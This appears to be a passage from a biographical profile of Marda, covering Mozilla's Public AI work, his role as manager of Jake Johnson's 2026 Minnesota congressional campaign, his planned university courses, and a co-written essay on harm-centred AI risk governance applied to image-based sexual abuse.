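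There are few public records of his other appearances for Mozilla. The Social Science Research Council lists him as a workshop participant but gives no date or subject. In the week the paper came out, Mozilla co-hosted a workshop on Public AI in Washington with the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator and the Economic Security Project. He may well have attended, but no attendance list is public. Mozilla, Meta and Hugging Face each drew on the Columbia Convening in comments to the US Commerce Department on open models, but no known policy submission from Mozilla names him.

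### Public AI at Mozilla in 2025 and 2026

Mozilla kept the idea after Marda left. *A Vision for AI and Data* makes "Create a public interest counterpoint in AI" one of Mozilla's strategic pillars, in wording close to the title of the 2024 launch post. In November 2025, Surman told Axios that Mozilla was starting a social enterprise through which communities would own and share training data, which he compared to Wikipedia. This appears to be the Mozilla Data Collective, which Mozilla was inviting people to join by August 2026. The collective addresses the shortage of open datasets, a problem Marda and his co-authors had promised to work on when they endorsed OSI's definition.

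Public AI still gets a small part of Mozilla's budget. Mozilla expected to spend about $650 million in 2026, about 80% of it on core products such as Firefox, according to eWeek's *Mozilla’s $1.4B AI Rebel Alliance Strategy*. That leaves about $130 million for everything else.

Surman has meanwhile made the case for open source AI to governments that want to depend less on American technology companies. In Fortune (2026), he cited a study by the investment firm a16z and OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, which found that open source models' share of usage had risen from 1–2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% by mid-2025. The rise is good evidence that developers are interested, but OpenRouter's customers choose among models more freely than most people do, so the share across the whole market is probably lower.

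Alpha Chat, an open source chatbot, was the nearest thing to a Public AI product. The non-profit Current AI launched it in 2026, after Mozilla, Hugging Face, MIT Media Lab and seven other organizations had built it in seven weeks, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind*. Bdeir, by then at Current AI, rejected the idea that such efforts must match large companies' spending. Asked whether $3.2 million in grants could make a difference, she replied that "scale is not always the measure".

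## Teaching and a congressional campaign, from May 2025

Marda left Mozilla in the spring of 2025. On March 12, Northwestern University's *New Master’s Program Welcomes Lee, Marda* (2025) still described him as Mozilla's technical lead for AI governance. On May 12, he announced on Bluesky that he was starting as campaign manager for Jake Johnson, a congressional candidate in Minnesota's 1st District. Some Mozilla pages still list him in his old post, but Brown's Data Science Institute and the Knight First Amendment Institute's biography both describe it as a former job.

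Marda gave his reasons in a short series of posts. Johnson had taught him math in high school. Johnson was the son of a garbage collector and a meter reader, had relied on Medicaid and food assistance, and had attended college with the help of federal Pell Grants. He then taught in public schools for 19 years and, as a union leader, helped negotiate contracts for more than 1,000 school employees in Rochester.

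The other reason was the Republican incumbent, Brad Finstad. Marda accused him of neglecting the district while supporting tariffs, cuts to the social safety net and a ban on nearly all abortions. He also pointed out that Finstad was a founding member of the caucus backing DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive. Tim Walz, a Democrat, had held the seat before he became governor, and Marda predicted that Johnson would "flip this seat again".

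None of these reasons involved AI. As a student, Marda had wanted to bring technical skills into government because he thought Congress lacked them, but he didn't present the new job as a way to do that.

### The race against Finstad

Finstad had won by about 17 points in 2024. Johnson had never run for office, and he launched his campaign at a pizza restaurant in front of about 50 people. In *After years in GOP hands, Democrats see a shot*, a 2026 Star Tribune article, the head of the local Democratic party told Kashiwagi that even she had doubted his chances at the time. Republicans were still confident of holding the seat. Gregg Peppin, a Republican strategist, said he saw no Democratic wave forming in the district and expected Finstad to remain popular.

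Money came in faster than anyone would expect for a first-time candidate in such a district. Jake Johnson for Congress, the campaign's website, reported these figures for 2026:

- In the first quarter, Johnson raised over $470,000, at least $130,000 more than Finstad.
- In the second quarter, he raised over $650,000 and was ahead by more than $100,000 again.
- By the summer, his total had passed $2 million, from over 32,000 donations. More than 93% of them were for $100 or less, and none came from corporate political action committees.

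Johnson held a town hall meeting in each of the district's 21 counties that summer and criticized Finstad for holding none in person. Two election forecasters, the Cook Political Report and Sabato's Crystal Ball, stopped rating the seat as safely Republican. In the fall, the campaign publicized a poll with Johnson ahead 47% to 46% and, less than two weeks before the election, another that showed a tie. Both polls turned out to be very close to the result, although campaigns tend to publicize polls that suit them.

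Johnson led by 324 votes after the election on November 3, close enough for Finstad to request a recount at public expense. Officials in all 21 counties recounted the ballots by hand. The Associated Press called the race on December 3, with Johnson 317 votes ahead out of about 325,000, according to ABC News' *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota US House district following recount* (2026). That is a margin of about 0.1 percentage points. As of December 5, the state canvassing board was due to review challenged ballots and certify the result on December 8, according to MPR News' *Recount in Minnesota's 1st Congressional District starts Monday* (2026).

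The national mood clearly helped. Democrats won 260 House seats, their largest majority since 1992, with two races still undecided. Molly Castle Work wrote in MPR News' *Democrat Jake Johnson claims victory, but recount likely in 1st district race* (2026) that Johnson had capitalized on President Trump's growing unpopularity and on anger over fuel prices, which the war with Iran had driven up. Johnson credited his grassroots approach, including volunteers knocking on tens of thousands of doors.

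A national swing probably accounts for most of the 17 points, but the final margin was so small that the campaign's own work could easily have decided the race. A campaign manager usually runs the budget, the staff and the schedule, but no public account shows which decisions were Marda's, so the size of his contribution is unclear.

Marda was very likely still the campaign's manager on Election Day, since nothing suggests that he left or was replaced. This isn't certain, because the biographies at Brown and the Knight Institute that give him the title are undated, though the Knight Institute's probably dates from 2026, when he published an essay there. He has not announced a next job, and there is no sign so far that he will join Johnson's staff in Congress.

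### The candidate's position on data centers

AI became an issue in the campaign mainly because companies wanted to build data centers in the district. Google planned one in Pine Island, near Rochester. On August 19, 2026, Johnson went there to call for a moratorium on building data centers, according to Jake Johnson for Congress' *Jake Johnson Releases Plan Calling for Data Center Moratorium* (2026). He said voters had raised the subject at almost every town hall meeting.

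The moratorium would be conditional. *Jake Johnson’s Plan to Stop Data Centers from Exploiting Southern Minnesota*, published by his campaign, set four conditions for any new data center: local electricity bills must not rise, the project must protect land and resources, southern Minnesota must get the economic gains, and the approval process must be open. Johnson also joined a protest in Pine Island, filmed a television ad at the proposed site and attacked Finstad for taking money from Google.

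These arguments concern land, electricity and corporate influence, and would apply to a data center used for any purpose. None of the campaign's press release headlines from the spring of 2026 to Election Day is about regulating AI itself. In the closest one, the campaign complained about a Finstad television ad with a fake photo of Johnson. The campaign quoted local television stations as reporting that the scene "never happened" and that the image "raises questions about AI".

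Marda may have helped with the plan, but the campaign's positions don't necessarily reflect his own views, because a campaign manager works for the candidate's positions whether or not he shares them. In 2024, he called for more public computing infrastructure for AI, which would need data centers. That proposal is compatible with the moratorium if the new centers meet Johnson's conditions, but Marda hasn't publicly said what he thinks of the moratorium.

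### Courses at Northwestern and Brown

In March 2025, before Marda joined the campaign, Northwestern University announced that he would teach "Navigating AI and Data Governance" in winter 2026. The course, on practical methods for people who work in technology policy, was part of a new master's program in technology, people and policy in the School of Education and Social Policy. Northwestern also reported that Marda was on the steering committee of the Tech Talent Project, where he had once been an intern.

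Marda, who has degrees in political science and computer science, joined Brown's online master's program in data science as an adjunct. The Data Science Institute lists two courses that he "will be teaching", "Fairness & Bias" and "Advanced Topics in AI Governance". At the other university, he was to teach governance to future policy professionals.

It is unclear whether any of the three courses has run. Both universities announced them in the future tense, and no syllabus appears to be public. The Northwestern course would have fallen mid-campaign. Marda's title of adjunct lecturer confirms his appointments but not that he taught, since he was already using the Northwestern title well before his course there was due to start.

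### An essay on AI risk

Marda has published little on AI since he joined the campaign. Apart from the second Columbia convening's proceedings, which came out of his time at Mozilla, his only known work is an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, written with Deirdre Mulligan, a technology policy scholar at Berkeley, and Victor Zhenyi Wang. The essay is undated, but it cites web pages accessed on February 25, 2026, so they must have finished it after that, during the campaign.

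In *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, Mulligan, Marda and Wang argue that AI policy has come to focus too much on models and not enough on the people AI hurts. They distinguish between a harm, which is a negative effect that has happened, and a hazard, which makes a future harm more likely. For example, a fake nude image of a real woman is a harm, while a model that can produce one is a hazard.

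Mulligan and colleagues propose a "sociotechnical" approach, in which policymakers start with a harm, map everything that contributes to it, including people, organizations and laws as well as software, and then choose the best places to intervene. This reverses the order of much work on AI safety, in which researchers test what a model can do, work out how that ability might lead to harm, and then add safeguards to the model or restrict access to it.

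Their analogy is Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people in 2005. The levees' failure led to a new $14.5 billion flood control system. But hollowed-out public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths, and better levees didn't fix those problems. In the same way, companies could make steady progress on testing their models without much reducing the harm AI does.

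The essay also covers who should do this work. Current rules mostly leave it to the companies that develop or use AI, which have the technical knowledge and staff but aren't independent and don't represent the public. Mulligan and colleagues therefore want to divide the work among different bodies according to four qualities taken from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal: independence, representativeness, expertise and the capacity to carry out the task.

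They apply all this to image-based sexual abuse, which covers both real intimate images shared without consent and AI-generated fakes. Several of the measures they describe are voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained from companies in 2024.

| Where to intervene | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Dataset developers, with groups that support victims | Remove abusive images before anyone trains a model on them |
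| Model outputs | Model developers, with outside experts and auditors | Test models and filter what they produce |
| Software | GitHub | Prohibit the sharing of tools designed to make such images |
| Payments | Payment companies | Limit services to businesses that produce or publish them |
| Search | Microsoft | Remove copies of images that victims have reported from Bing's results |
| Hosting | Websites and apps | Take images down when a victim gives notice, as a 2025 federal law requires |

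Model developers appear in only one row, and even there they need help deciding what counts as abuse. Mulligan and colleagues think dataset developers are better placed than model developers to clean training data, because cleaning a dataset once protects every model that later uses it. The precedent is the handling of child sexual abuse material, where experts at a non-profit, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, identify illegal images and share digital fingerprints that many companies use to find and remove copies.

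The essay ends with four recommendations:

- Policymakers should begin by mapping the technical and organizational causes of the harm they want to reduce.
- Organizations that use AI should assess the risks of their own specific uses, rather than every risk AI might pose.
- Regulators should require companies, or at least give them incentives, to bring in outside experts.
- Governments and companies should pay for the research and testing facilities that this approach needs.

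The second of these already had some support from both parties. The Biden administration had told federal agencies to assess particular uses of AI, and the Trump administration reissued that guidance.

The argument works well for sexual images. The harm is familiar, the victims can say what happened to them, and the images pass through companies that can block them. The argument is harder to apply to a harm that hasn't happened yet. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, policymakers could hardly wait for victims before mapping the causes, and the person misusing the model would not carry out a risk assessment. Restricting the model or its training data may be one of the few options left.

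Mulligan and colleagues accept part of this, calling work on models necessary but insufficient and citing research suggesting that filtering training data can be highly effective against some harms from open-weight models. But they note that people can get around many safeguards on a model or switch to a model without them. They say they aim to structure the debate over model-centered governance rather than settle it, although their recommendations mostly side with critics of that approach.

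The essay extends the view of safety in the first Columbia paper, which Marda had co-written at Mozilla. That paper left open the problem of people who run downloaded models without safeguards. The essay partly addresses this by adding measures that involve payment companies, websites and the law. These can make abusive images harder to spread and sell, even if nobody can stop a person from making them at home.
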